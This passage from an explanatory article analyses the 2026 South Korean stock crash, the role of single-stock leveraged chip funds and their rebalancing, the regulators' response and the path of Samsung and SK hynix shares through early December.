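A 20 per cent fall forces the sale of an eighth of the shares, and a 25 per cent fall almost a third. Those sales lower the price further, which can trigger margin calls for other borrowers.

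The Chinese investment bank CICC estimated that falls of 16 to 36 per cent would trigger margin calls in Korea, according to *韩国股市重挫，芯片巨头直线跳水* (2026), an article by the financial outlet 券商中国. CICC put investors' leverage, their total holdings divided by their own money, at about two to five times. The investor above, with leverage of 2.5, gets a call after a fall of 16 per cent, while one who borrows only half the purchase price gets a call after a fall of 30 per cent. CICC added that borrowing was at a record in won but not extreme relative to the market's value.

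Neither chip share fell as much as 16 per cent on 23 June. The threshold for a margin call is also measured from the price an investor paid, so anyone who had bought SK hynix in the spring was far from a call. Brokers normally give borrowers at least a day to find the money, so most forced sales would have come on Wednesday or later, but the KOSPI rose on Wednesday and Thursday. Some borrowers may have sold on Tuesday to avoid a call.

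The KOSDAQ index of smaller companies closed on Friday 26 June about 12 per cent below its Monday level, without the midweek recovery that helped holders of chip shares. Forced sales were a greater danger for holders of these smaller companies, and the danger grew for everyone in July, when prices fell much further.

### How a fund doubles a daily move

On 27 May, 16 funds tied to Samsung or SK hynix began trading in Seoul. According to AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, 14 aim to return twice the share's daily move, and two inverse funds aim to return twice the opposite. The ten-stock rule had barred such funds until the government changed it in April.

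The regulator allowed single-stock leveraged funds because it wanted Korean investors to have a version at home with stronger protection, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026). Similar funds on Korean shares had been trading in Hong Kong since 2025.

A fund that returns twice a share's daily move must start each day with twice its own assets invested in that share. With 100 won from investors, it holds a position of 200, using borrowed money or futures for the rest. If the share falls by 10 per cent, the position is worth 180 and the fund's own assets are worth 80. Twice 80 is 160, so the fund has to sell 20 before the next day. If the share rises by 10 per cent, the fund has to buy 20.

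The same steps give the general rule. Let A be the fund's assets at the start of the day, L its multiple and r the share's return.

position after the move: LA(1 + r)

assets after the move: A(1 + Lr)

position needed for the next day: LA(1 + Lr)

rebalancing trade: LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1) × r × A

For L = 2, the trade is twice the day's return times the fund's assets. An inverse fund has L = −2, which makes L(L − 1) equal to 6, so its trade is three times as large for the same assets. It also sells after a fall and buys after a rise, so inverse funds add to the trades of ordinary leveraged funds instead of offsetting them. Inverse funds had little effect in June only because they were small.

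### Why a fund can lose money when the share does not

Buying after rises and selling after falls loses money when prices swing. If a share rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent, 100 won becomes 110 and then 99, a loss of 1 per cent. The fund gains 20 per cent and then loses 20 per cent, so 100 won becomes 120 and then 96. It loses 4 per cent because it enlarged its position just before the fall. An investor who borrowed to buy twice as many shares and made no daily adjustment would have lost 2 per cent.

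By Thursday 25 June, SK hynix shares were back at Monday's closing price, but a fund that exactly doubled their daily moves would have lost about 3.5 per cent over those three days. After Friday's fall, the shares were 8 per cent below Monday's close, and the fund would have been down almost 20 per cent.

The losses grew over the following month. *The SEC should ban the products behind South Korea’s recent market meltdown* (Puckrin, 2026) cites calculations by Hanyang Securities that Samsung fell 15.2 per cent and SK hynix 18.4 per cent between 27 May and 22 July, while their leveraged funds fell 40.2 and 49.4 per cent. Hanyang also simulated a year of similar swings, in which the funds lost 63 to 75 per cent even though both shares ended where they had begun.

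That result is close to what theory predicts. If a share ends the year unchanged and its annual volatility is σ, a fund that doubles its daily moves keeps roughly e^(−σ²) of its value. At a volatility of 100 per cent (σ = 1), the fund loses about 63 per cent.

### How much the funds had to sell

The nearest official count of the funds' size before the crash is for Friday 19 June, when 2x funds tracking SK hynix held 9.15 trillion won and those tracking Samsung held 5.22 trillion. *Retail Investors Pour 8 Trillion Won into Semiconductor 2x ETFs* (Park, 2026) reports these figures from a study by Jang Geun-hyuk of the Korea Capital Market Institute. The total of 14.4 trillion won is in line with the Bloomberg figure of more than $9 billion in The Asia Business Daily's *Warning Lights Flash for Leveraged ETFs as Korean AI Stocks Plunge*.

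The SK hynix funds had nearly doubled in nine days, growing by 4.31 trillion won from 4.84 trillion on 10 June. Jang attributes about 3.6 trillion of the increase to rising prices, not new money. A rally therefore enlarges the funds, so they sell more after the next steep fall.

SK hynix rose another 5.6 per cent on Monday 22 June, which would have lifted the SK hynix funds to about 10.2 trillion won. If the Samsung funds stayed at 5.2 trillion won, the formula gives the following trades for the rest of the week. These estimates exclude new money and the inverse funds, and the totals come from unrounded figures.

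| Required rebalancing, trillion won | 23 June | 24 June | 25 June | 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix funds | −2.5 | +0.2 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Samsung funds | −1.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −3.8 | +0.9 | +2.5 | −2.2 |

The funds had to sell about 3.8 trillion won on Tuesday, then buy 3.5 trillion over the next two days as prices recovered. The true figures may be lower because, as Jang notes, dealers hold some fund units as trading inventory, so not all of the funds' assets affect the market. Tuesday's sale comes to about 2.8 trillion won if we count only the units that individuals owned on 19 June and again allow for Monday's rise in SK hynix.

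The funds did only about half of their selling in shares, because they hold the rest of their positions in futures. Jang estimates, for instance, that the SK hynix funds bought 260 billion won of shares and 270 billion won of futures on 19 June, after a rise of 2.9 per cent. The formula gives 505 billion won for that day, within 5 per cent of Jang's total of 530 billion.

Selling in futures can still lead to selling in shares, as Kim (2026) describes for 8 June in *Samsung Nix Leverage ETF Swells by 10 Trillion Won*. Demand from the new funds had made Samsung and SK hynix futures too expensive relative to the shares. When the funds cut their positions, the futures became cheaper than the shares, so arbitrage traders bought futures and sold shares. Brokers and asset managers sold a net 2.5 trillion won of shares that day, because of both the arbitrage and the funds' cuts. The institutions'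 selling on 23 June probably also included a good deal of rebalancing.

By Zhao's figures, a Hong Kong fund that aims to double SK hynix's daily return grew to as much as 25.9 trillion won, more than twice the combined peak of the eight Korean SK hynix funds. It gets its exposure through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays it the return on the share. The bank usually protects itself by holding SK hynix shares, and has to adjust that holding at the Seoul close, as a Korean fund would.

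At their peak, the leveraged funds tied to SK hynix held a total of 37.5 trillion won. If they were close to that size on 22 June, after SK hynix had risen for eight sessions in a row, they and their banks had to sell about 9 trillion won's worth the next day, more than half of SK hynix's usual daily trading. Sales by foreign banks normally count as foreign selling in the Korean data, so some of what analysts described as profit-taking by foreigners may have been rebalancing for the Hong Kong fund.

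### Were the funds too small to matter?

The most quoted statistics on each side of the debate are poor measures of the funds' effect on prices. AMRO reports that turnover in the funds reached about 40 per cent of the KOSPI's on peak days. The funds' daily turnover rate was 122.5 per cent, according to Financial News' *‘Samsung Electronics and SK hynix leveraged ETF’ plunges 25%* (2026), so the average unit changed hands more than once a day. But when one investor sells a unit to another, the fund does not have to trade any shares. Most of this turnover is people trading with each other, though dealers who take the other side may hedge in the shares for a few minutes or hours.

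The funds' assets were below 1 per cent of the two companies' market value, as their defenders point out, but that is also a poor measure of their influence because hardly any of a company's shares trade on a given day. Zhao gives the example of 5 June, when SK hynix fell 9.9 per cent and leveraged funds worldwide had to sell 4.3 trillion won. That was 0.3 per cent of the company's market value but 36 per cent of an average day's trading.

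The funds' trades are better compared with the total trading at the time they are made. Most funds rebalance in or near the closing auction, from 3:20 to 3:30 p.m., so that their trades match the closing price, which investors use to judge the funds' performance. The typical closing auction in SK hynix handles about 1.1 trillion won. On 23 June the Korean SK hynix funds had to sell about 1.2 trillion won of shares, not counting futures and the Hong Kong fund.

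Trading shifted towards the close after the funds arrived. On days when prices moved by more than 10 per cent, the closing auction's share of trading rose from 6.6 to 9.1 per cent for SK hynix and from 5.3 to 8.9 per cent for Samsung, according to DB Securities figures in Financial News' *The Appropriate Size of Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs Is 550 Billion Won* (2026).

Estimates of the funds' share of trading differ by a factor of ten. Jang puts rebalancing at an average of 2.1 per cent of daily trading in SK hynix, and usually between 1 and 4 per cent. Zhao's average is 22.4 per cent, mainly because Jang includes only the Korean funds' trades in shares up to 19 June, while Zhao adds futures and the Hong Kong fund and continues through July. The Korean funds account for about a third of Zhao's total, and roughly half of their trades are in shares, so counting only those trades would reduce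 Zhao's average to about 4 per cent. The wider count is more relevant to the pressure on SK hynix's price, because the Hong Kong fund's banks sell into the same auction.

### How traders can make the effect larger

Anyone can work out the funds' closing trade in advance from their published assets and the day's price. A trader who sees SK hynix down 8 per cent at 2 p.m. knows that the funds will soon have to sell. The trader can sell first and buy the shares back at the close, when the funds' selling has pushed the price lower.

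In theory this could be harmless or even helpful, because traders who know that a large sale is coming can prepare to buy. Studies of leveraged funds in the United States have mostly found small effects. Zhao argues that the effect depends on how large the funds are relative to the market. If they are large, the traders' early selling deepens the day's fall, which forces the funds to sell even more.

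Zhao measures this feedback with a "loop gain", the extra fall that rebalancing causes for each 1 per cent a share has already fallen. If the loop gain is 0.5, a fall of 1 per cent leads to another 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 per cent

Zhao estimates an average loop gain of 0.58 for SK hynix and 0.22 for Samsung after the launch. Most American shares with leveraged funds have values between 0.03 and 0.10. Other investors weaken the feedback by buying when a price looks too low. With their trades included, overnight news that justifies a 1 per cent move shifts SK hynix by 1.69 per cent and Samsung by 1.18 per cent. Early trading by speculators accounts for about a quarter of the excess movement.

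The effect may also spread from one company to the other. Woo (2026), in *The Loop-Gain Matrix*, found that since the launch, Samsung's price tended to reverse overnight after large moves in SK hynix, and more strongly when the SK hynix funds were larger. Other pairs of large Korean companies showed no comparable pattern. Woo estimates that about 41 per cent of the variation in Samsung's closing-price distortions came from SK hynix funds. Index trading and shared market makers could spread the pressure between the two companies' shares, and might spread it to others.

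### Did the funds deepen the fall?

If rebalancing pushes closing prices too far, they should partly reverse the next day. Zhao tested this using overnight moves in American share indices, which Korean investors know before their market opens. After the leveraged funds launched, Samsung and SK hynix shares reversed about 75 per cent of their first-day response to these moves by the next close. They showed no such reversal before the launch, nor did other large Korean companies or American shares with leveraged funds in the same period. This is the best evidence that the funds affected prices, but it comes from about two months of trading, and the reversal could plausibly be anywhere from 17 per cent to more than 100 per cent.

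Zhao then used a model to estimate that, without the feedback, SK hynix's annual volatility between late May and the end of July would have been 100 per cent instead of 136.7, and Samsung's 102.1 instead of 115.3. The funds had much less effect on where prices ended up. SK hynix fell 50 per cent from peak to trough in July, and would have fallen 44 to 49 per cent without them.

Jang's earlier study gives more reason for doubt. SK hynix's volatility rose from 90 to 101 per cent between the launch and 19 June, but Micron's rose from 85 to 126 and the Philadelphia semiconductor index's from 46 to 75. Chip shares had become more volatile everywhere, including those the Korean funds did not own. This weakens simple before-and-after comparisons, such as the rise in SK hynix's average daily trading range from 5.1 to 7.8 per cent in Financial News' *Even the Enforcement Decree Was Amended to Open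 Up ETFs* (2026). It matters less for Zhao, who compares the two companies with others over the same days. Jang's data also stop just before the crash, when the funds were close to their largest.

Investors in the funds may have offset some of the rebalancing by buying more units, as Jang found individuals did when prices fell. Each new won invested makes a fund buy 2 won of exposure, so fully offsetting Tuesday's sale of 3.8 trillion won would have taken 1.9 trillion won of new money that day. *Leveraged chip ETFs lure W7tr in 1 month despite chip rout* (Im, 2026) reports that the funds took in 7.34 trillion won between 16 June and 15 July, an average of about a third of a trillion a day. Even several times that average on 23 June would have offset only part of the selling.

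The trading on 23 June only partly fits the case against the funds. The KOSPI's afternoon slide came without any clear news and continued after the halt, when the funds had most to sell. But Zhao's result concerns news that arrives overnight, and the index opened almost unchanged that day. The rebound doesn't fit either, because SK hynix had the larger funds and should have recovered more on Wednesday, but Samsung rose far more, on hopes of a share buyback.

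On Friday 26 June the funds again had to sell, this time about 2.2 trillion won's worth, but the KOSPI recovered a third of its loss during the afternoon. That recovery is harder to explain if funds were simply driving the market down at the close. The amount they had to sell shrank as prices rose from their lows, so rebalancing cannot have been strong enough to keep the market falling once buyers returned.

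Lee (2026), in *Urgent Need for Total Volume Management and Trading Diversification*, argues that the funds amplify price movements but do not start them. AMRO takes a similar view. It calls the evidence mixed but concludes that a fund tied to one company can make that company's shares more volatile, along with any index in which the company has a large weight. Both views fit the events of June better than the claim that the funds caused the crash.

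Zhao's volatility figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If the feedback enlarged the falls on 23 June by the same proportion as average volatility, SK hynix would have lost about 9 per cent without it and Samsung about 11. The KOSPI would then have fallen by about 8.7 per cent instead of 9.99, not counting any spillover to other companies. That fall would still have been enough to halt trading, and it would have been about four times the Nasdaq's.

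## What did the Korean authorities do?

South Korea allowed single-stock leveraged funds in April 2026, then spent the second half of the year trying to shrink them. Rules that took effect on 31 July made the funds much harder for individuals to buy, and trading in them fell by about 94 per cent in under two weeks. Korean shares still had large daily swings months later. The authorities relied mostly on voluntary agreements to govern the funds' end-of-day trades. The government also prepared a stabilisation fund to buy shares directly, but the fund had bought none by early December.

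### Why regulators allowed the funds

Korean investors could already buy such funds abroad through their brokers' phone apps. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's top financial regulator, wanted to keep that money at home, and the cabinet approved the change on 21 April. President Lee Jae Myung later gave another reason, saying officials had told him that domestic funds would reduce demand for dollars (Jun, 2026, *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*).

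The FSC capped the funds' leverage at two times and restricted them to companies with at least 10 per cent of the market's value and 5 per cent of its trading. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix qualified on first-quarter figures, according to Financial News' *May 22 launch planned for 2x leveraged products* (2026). A fund's trades move the price of a large, heavily traded share less than that of a small one. But the rule also meant that all the funds tracked the two companies whose shares could move the KOSPI most.

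The regulators also reviewed these funds unusually fast. An opposition lawmaker told a parliamentary audit in October that new funds take an average of 62 days to pass their reviews, but these took 29. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which polices financial firms, had started its review before the exchange finished its own. Its governor, Lee Chan-jin, said the FSS had hurried to meet a timetable the FSC had already announced. Jun points out that a quick review may still be careful. The audit did not establish who had set the timetable.

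At first the funds did little to reduce Korean demand for foreign leveraged products. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's leveraged chip ETFs struggle to bring investors home* that Korean investors' net purchases of leveraged products among their 50 most-bought US-listed securities rose from $490 million to $1.65 billion in the month to 1 July. The Financial Services Commission said in July that the launch had absorbed demand for similar foreign products. Some money may have returned to Korea from Hong Kong, but the Hong Kong fund on SK hynix still grew larger than all its Korean rivals combined.

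### Warnings before the crash

The FSS issued a consumer alert later in June. Samsung had dropped 18.0 per cent between 4 and 8 June, and leveraged funds tied to its shares had lost as much as 35.9 per cent, Digital Today reports. Korean shares can move by at most 30 per cent in a day, so the FSS warned that such a fund could lose 60 per cent in one session.

Lee Chan-jin went further at a press briefing on Monday 22 June, saying that he regretted not having done more to stop the funds. He was worried about heavy turnover and volatility, and about how little the funds had achieved. The KOSPI closed at its record high that day and crashed on 23 June. Financial News' *Urgent Improvements Needed for the Volatility-Boosting Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix* (2026), an editorial published the day after the crash, quoted his regret alongside the losses, although he had spoken before they occurred.

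One of his figures was doubtful. *Mixed messages on leveraged ETFs fuel investor confusion* (Jun, 2026) reports that he said the funds could earn brokers up to 10 trillion won in commissions, while the head of the industry association put their revenue since the launch at about 50 billion won. An FSS official said the larger figure was an annual projection, but 50 billion won in about four weeks comes to less than 1 trillion won a year, so this explains little of the difference.

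### The rules of July and August

The president asked for measures on 15 July (Park, 2026, *President orders swift measures on risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs*). The FSC announced the first set the next day, 23 days after the crash of 23 June, and the finance ministry added more on 29 July.

| Measure | Start | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No new single-stock leveraged products | 16 July | Growth in the number of funds |
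| No advertising or marketing | 16 July | Demand from new investors |
| Minimum deposit of 30 million won, in cash | 31 July | Size of the funds, and buyers who cannot afford the losses |
| Price within 2 per cent of a fund's value, instead of 3 | 19 August | Buyers who pay too much |
| Three hours of training, instead of two | by 19 August | Buyers who do not understand the funds |
| Mock trading on at least five days | 19 August | The same, and impulsive buying |
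| Trading lots of 20 units | planned for November | Small speculative purchases |
| Limit on each investor's exposure | announced 29 July without a date | Size of individual losses |
| Higher trading costs | announced 29 July without a date | Very frequent trading |
| Legal power to take emergency steps | announced 29 July without a date | Lack of tools in a crisis |

The most important change was to the deposit rule. Investors had needed a deposit of 10 million won and could count shares and bonds towards it at 70 per cent of their market value, so someone with 14.3 million won of shares and no cash qualified. The authorities raised the minimum to 30 million won, about $20,000, and existing holders also had to meet it before buying more.

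The FSC had planned to raise the required deposit around 5 August and stop counting securities towards it around 19 August. Financial News (2026) complained that the measures most likely to limit buying would take between three weeks and four months to take effect. On 24 July, *FSC Announces Early Implementation of Strengthened Deposit Requirement for Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (Financial Services Commission, 2026) brought both changes forward to 31 July. The FSC also closed a loophole. Korean share sales take two trading days to settle, but brokers had treated the proceeds as cash immediately, so an investor could sell shares and buy a leveraged fund within minutes. From 31 July, the proceeds counted towards the deposit only once the money arrived.

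The limit on price gaps deals with a different risk. Buyers and sellers set a fund's price on the exchange, so the price can drift from the value of the fund's holdings. Brokers called liquidity providers post orders to keep the two close. With a gap of 3 per cent, an investor pays 10,300 won for holdings worth 10,000 won and loses the extra 300 won when the gap closes. The new limit cuts that loss to 200 won but does not reduce the funds' effect on Samsung or SK hynix.

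Training and mock trading are meant to teach investors how a fund can lose money even when the share returns to its starting price. The Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026) requires at least an hour of mock trading on each of five days. New investors therefore cannot join a rally on the day they notice it, and this delay may help them as much as the lessons do.

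In October, officials were still working out how people with fewer than 20 units could sell them after hours under the plan for 20-unit lots, and the FSC intended to publish guidance in November, according to TMTPost's *为抑制投机，韩国拟上调个股杠杆ETF交易单位* (2026).

The measures of 29 July came from an emergency meeting on the second consecutive day of trading halts. Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol had apologised to parliament earlier that day, saying the authorities should have examined the funds more carefully, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026). Officials gave 20 per cent of a person's total investments as an example of a limit, 김 (2026) reports in *단일종목 레버리지 개인별 투자한도로 총량관리*.

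### Could the funds use less leverage in a crisis?

Officials pointed to Hong Kong as an example for the emergency powers. Funds there may now change their multiple from day to day, up to a maximum of two. Conventus Law explains that this lets managers reduce the multiple during heavy trading. This can help, but only if they reduce it early.

If the shares fall 10 per cent, a fund that began the day with 100 won of net assets and a leverage multiple of two must sell 20 won of shares to return to that multiple. Cutting the multiple to 1.5 instead would mean selling 60 won, which would make the day's fall worse. A fund that began the day at 1.5 would have to sell only 7.5 won to stay there. Flexible leverage works better after a rise, because the fund can let its multiple fall below two instead of buying more shares.

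### Did the rules work?

Turnover in the funds fell from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July to 0.7 trillion on 11 August, according to the Financial Services Commission. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the rules, because 30 July was the last day to buy under the old deposit requirement and came straight after two trading halts. But trading was still at one-nineteenth of its earlier level at the end of August, according to Financial News' *Targeting 'Samsung Electronics', Leverage Frenzy Crashes Over 30 Million Won Barrier* (2026).

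But the funds' rebalancing depends on their assets, not their turnover. Investors withdrew a net 1.4 trillion won between 4 and 10 August, about a tenth of what the funds had held on 19 June. If nearly all of that came from funds with a multiple of two, a 10 per cent fall in the shares would force the funds to sell about 0.28 trillion won less than it would have before the withdrawals. However, to pay those investors, the funds had to cut their positions by about 2.8 trillion won within a week, so the rules also caused some selling.

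The deposit rule may also deepen price falls. Many of the individuals whose buying had partly offset the funds' rebalancing can no longer buy when prices fall, but the funds still have to sell.

The market had fewer extreme days after the rules began. Between the funds' launch on 27 May and 30 July, circuit breakers halted the main board seven times in about nine weeks. From 31 July to the end of November, they halted it twice in four months. This fits the view that the funds had made swings larger. However, chip shares had already lost much of their value by August, and the bad news of July might have caused several halts even without the funds.

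The KOSPI also continued to make large moves. From 24 to 30 November, it rose by more than 6 per cent on two of the five trading days and fell by more than 6 per cent on another. Smaller funds and less speculation were not enough to calm a market that depends so heavily on two companies.

Many investors had lost money before the rules took full effect. Individual investors at ten brokers realised losses of 2.32 trillion won on the funds between 27 May and 14 August, according to FSS data that Jun cites. That figure excludes losses on units they had not sold.

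### The main criticisms

AMRO argued that the rules mainly cool demand, and that regulators should also spread rebalancing over a longer period. On 28 July, the FSC chairman had already asked fund managers to do this, according to *단일종목 레버리지 거래 과도* (송, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *Financial Investment Industry Launches Voluntary Measures for Stable Single-Stock Leverage* reports that the managers agreed to move some trades to earlier in the day or after the close.

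AMRO's point still applies because the agreement is voluntary. Fund managers still want to match the closing price, so they may return to trading near the close. The agreement also does not bind the Hong Kong fund. Spreading out the trades would make them easier for the market to absorb, but would not reduce the total amount traded.

AMRO also warned that strict rules could send investors abroad again. The FSC tried to prevent this by applying the deposit, training and mock trading requirements to foreign single-stock funds too. But Financial News found signs in August that demand was moving to foreign leveraged products and to funds that track whole indices. If Koreans buy leveraged funds on American shares instead, the Korean market may become steadier while the investors run similar risks.

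Others thought the authorities had been too hard on small investors. Financial News' *If Only Retail Investors Are Targeted, Is a Leveraged ETF Really Fair?* (2026) reported criticism that the July rules were half-baked and put pressure only on individuals. The deposit rule does exclude people based on wealth, and someone with 30 million won in cash may understand the funds no better than someone with 10 million.

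Puckrin proposed an outright ban, but on American funds rather than Korean ones. Puckrin noted that a fund designed to double Tesla's daily moves had lost 51 per cent in six months, while Tesla's shares had fallen 20 per cent, and argued that compulsory courses had not protected Korean investors. This is a good reason to doubt that a third hour of training would help.

A ban would have been much easier in April than in July. Closing a fund means selling everything it holds, and the Korean funds had positions of almost 29 trillion won on 19 June. A Korean ban would also have left the larger Hong Kong fund in place. Stopping new funds while the old ones shrink avoids a sudden sale, but it leaves investors exposed for longer.

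### Limits on margin loans

In September the ten largest brokers agreed to lend less. From 1 October they would keep loans to customers below 90 per cent of their own capital, although the law allows 100 per cent (윤, 2026, *증권사 '빚투' 문턱 높인다*). From 19 October they would limit new loans for any share making up more than 15 per cent of their margin lending. They also planned to raise the minimum that borrowers must put up from 45 to 50 per cent.

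As prices fell further in November, the government turned to investors' existing loans. It suspended the 140 per cent collateral rule for margin loans from 9 November until 31 January 2027, according to *Taiwan, China tap market rescue funds. Why won't Korea?* (Lee, 2026). Brokers can now wait instead of selling a customer's shares into a falling market.

The suspension moves some of the risk from borrowers to brokers. An investor who bought shares worth 10 million won with a loan of 6 million has nothing left after a 40 per cent fall. If the broker has not sold the shares by then, it bears any further loss unless the customer can pay.

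### The stabilisation fund

A stock market stabilisation fund collects money from banks, brokers and insurers to buy shares when other buyers withdraw. The existing Korean fund dates from 2020, when financial institutions pledged 10.76 trillion won, but share prices recovered before the fund bought anything.

The president called direct intervention "undesirable" on 19 October, but on 22 November the government signalled for the first time that it might use the securities stabilisation fund. It also relaxed limits on share buybacks, according to The Korea Daily's *Securities Stabilization Fund* (2026), and announced three months of closer monitoring for illegal short selling. On 2 December the contributors paid in 1.076 trillion won, a tenth of their pledges, according to Jun's *Financial firms seek softer rules as stock stabilization fund may grow* (2026). No Korean stabilisation fund had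 bought shares since 2008.

Many reports give a figure of 20 trillion won, but that size had not been agreed. Contributors were discussing whether to double their pledges. A pledge ties up a bank's liquid assets even before any money is paid, because the bank must treat 40 per cent of the unpaid amount as cash it may have to hand over within 30 days, and hold enough liquid assets to cover it. The banks asked for looser rules, and regulators had not decided.

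The fund would mainly buy index products, such as exchange-traded funds that track the KOSPI 200. A large part of its money would therefore go into Samsung and SK hynix, but officials would not have to choose which companies to rescue.

Even 20 trillion won would be small for this market. Daily trading often exceeds 40 trillion won, and foreign investors had sold a net 224 trillion won of main-board shares by 27 November, according to *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout* (Lee, 2026). The existing pledges came to 0.25 per cent of the value of Korean shares, compared with 0.92 per cent in March 2020. One fund manager told Lee that foreign selling would dilute the effect of anything below 25 trillion to 30 trillion won.

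Supporters hope the fund can restore confidence, perhaps without buying anything. The KOSPI rose 6.21 per cent on 30 November, when institutions began making their contributions. But it had fallen 6.16 per cent on the 25th, three days after the government's first signal, and began to recover on the 26th. Record November exports also lifted shares on 1 December, according to *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (Lee, 2026).

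The evidence from earlier funds is not much clearer. The fund set up in 1990 failed to stop the market from falling. Shares recovered after the purchases of 2003 and 2008, but the economic pressures that had pushed them down eased at about the same time. Officials have not published the conditions for spending the new money, because they fear that doing so would move the market.

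## What happened to the chip shares after June?

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix shares fell steeply in July, recovered part of the loss by September and reached new lows in November. On 25 November, Samsung shares traded at about half their late-June price and SK hynix shares at about a third of theirs, although both companies were reporting record profits. The most convincing explanation is that investors expected those profits to shrink within a few years. American chip shares also fell over these months, but by about a third at most.

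### From the June record to December

The KOSPI closed at 9,114.55 on 22 June, which was still its record close in early December. On 20 November the index was 46.6 per cent below its peak for the year, according to Lee (2026) in *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*, which matches the fall from the June close. The table gives closing levels and approximate share prices calculated from daily percentage moves.

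| 2026 | KOSPI | Below record, per cent | Samsung Electronics, won | SK hynix, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 9,114.55 | 0 | about 353,500 | about 2,919,000 |
| 26 June | 8,411.21 | 7.7 | 339,500 | 2,673,000 |
| 29 July | 5,663.24 | 37.9 | – | – |
| 9 September | 7,051.64 | 22.6 | 269,500 | 1,856,000 |
| 6 November | 5,059.69 | 44.5 | about 188,700 | about 1,132,000 |
| 25 November | 4,697.51 | 48.5 | 170,700 | 1,030,000 |
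| 3 December | 5,518.27 | 39.5 | 201,000 | 1,337,000 |
| 4 December | 5,241.55 | 42.5 | 188,800 | 1,250,000 |

Even at its November low, the index was 11 per cent above its level at the end of 2025. The people who lost most had bought between April and July.

### July: good results and falling shares

On 7 July Samsung published early figures showing a 19-fold rise in quarterly operating profit, and its shares fell 6.9 per cent. Samsung's value had already more than doubled that year, so the share price already reflected expectations of excellent results. SK hynix fell 6 per cent. The selling spread west, as Stonor (2026) reported in *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback*. Micron fell 5.8 per cent before the New York market opened, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, fell 5.5 per cent.

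SK hynix listed in the United States later that week through American depositary receipts, which represent shares in a foreign company and trade in dollars, making it easier for Americans to invest. On Monday 13 July SK hynix fell more than 15 per cent in Seoul, and the KOSPI dropped below 6,800 during the afternoon, from 7,475.94 at the previous close. Profit-taking after the listing, the reason given in Financial News, can explain only part of the selling. SK hynix had closed at about 2.18 million won the Friday before, a quarter below its June peak, so anyone who had bought in late June to profit from the listing was already losing money.

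The full results at the end of the month did not help the shares. According to Kim's *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit* (2026), Samsung made an operating profit of 89.5 trillion won from April to June, nearly all of it from chips. Its division for phones, televisions and appliances made a loss, partly because components had become so expensive. SK hynix also made a record operating profit, of 60.5 trillion won (Kim mistakenly calls this revenue), but its shares fell more than 9 per cent that day.

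Kim also writes that SK hynix's profit fell short of expectations, whereas Ansari and Kyal (2026), in *SK Hynix postQ*, found that net income was well above forecasts and revenue slightly below. Income from outside the main business had raised net income, which made net income a poor guide to the memory business. DRAM sales were below analysts' forecasts, which was more worrying because the company's share price depended on the memory boom.

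### The recovery of August and September

The KOSPI gained almost 25 per cent between 29 July and 9 September, when it closed above 7,000 for the first time since 23 July (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI reclaims 7,000 as chip gains offset oil price worries*). Foreign investors and Korean institutions led the buying on 7 September, when the index rose 4.61 per cent. Brokers were calling for higher valuations of the two chip makers because they expected memory chips to stay scarce (Lee, 2026, *Foreign, institutional buying of chip stocks lifts KOSPI near 7,000*).

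Trade figures supported the brokers. Korea exported $34.1 billion of chips in the first 20 days of September, 259 per cent more than a year earlier, and Samsung rose to 274,000 won on the news (Park, 2026, *KOSPI regains 7,000 as Samsung Electronics shares surge on record chip exports*). A week later both chip shares fell by more than 5 per cent. Jun (2026, *KOSPI falls below 7,000 as chip heavyweights slide after Chuseok*) cites worries about AI supply chains and a rise in the 30-year US government bond yield to 5.519 per cent, its highest since 2004. The decline sped up in October, and by 20 November the index had lost 26 per cent in about a month and a half.

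### 6 November and the lows that followed

The KOSPI fell 5.28 per cent on 5 November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections. Investors feared that they would restrict the building of data centres. Park reports that Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called for a pause in new projects until there were safeguards for residents, citing water, power shortages and electricity bills.

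New York's reaction was more severe. The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 12.25 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite 5.52 per cent, according to Choi (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread*. Nvidia lost 9.3 per cent, its rival AMD 17.3 and Broadcom 10.6. In Seoul the next morning, SK hynix fell as much as 15.3 per cent in pre-market trading, and the exchange halted trading on the main board three minutes after the opening. SK hynix closed down 10.44 per cent and Samsung 6.35 per cent. The KOSPI lost 6.02 per cent, bringing its two-day loss to 11 per cent.

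On 17 November the KOSPI closed below 5,000 for the first time since February, at 4,968.48. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles below 5,000 for 1st time in 9 months*, attributes that day's selling to uncertainty over who would run Nvidia and to new American controls on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips. Some accounts date the fall below 5,000 to 6 November, when the index was below that level only during the day.

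Good news had little lasting effect. Shares fell 5.21 per cent on 20 November despite Anthropic's record IPO and strong results from Nvidia. *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low* (Lee, 2026) reports that investors were more concerned that Anthropic might later issue bonds. Nvidia's decision to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive produced a large rally on 24 November, but the chip shares lost all of those gains the next day. *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh* (Park, 2026) reports that Samsung fell 9.87 per cent and SK hynix 11.05 per cent on the 25th.

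The KOSPI then rose for six sessions in a row, gaining 17.5 per cent to reach 5,518.27 on 3 December. The next day it was up almost 3 per cent in the morning but closed down 5.01 per cent. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026) attributes the reversal to profit-taking and to a report that OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was running below its internal target.

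### How much the companies earned

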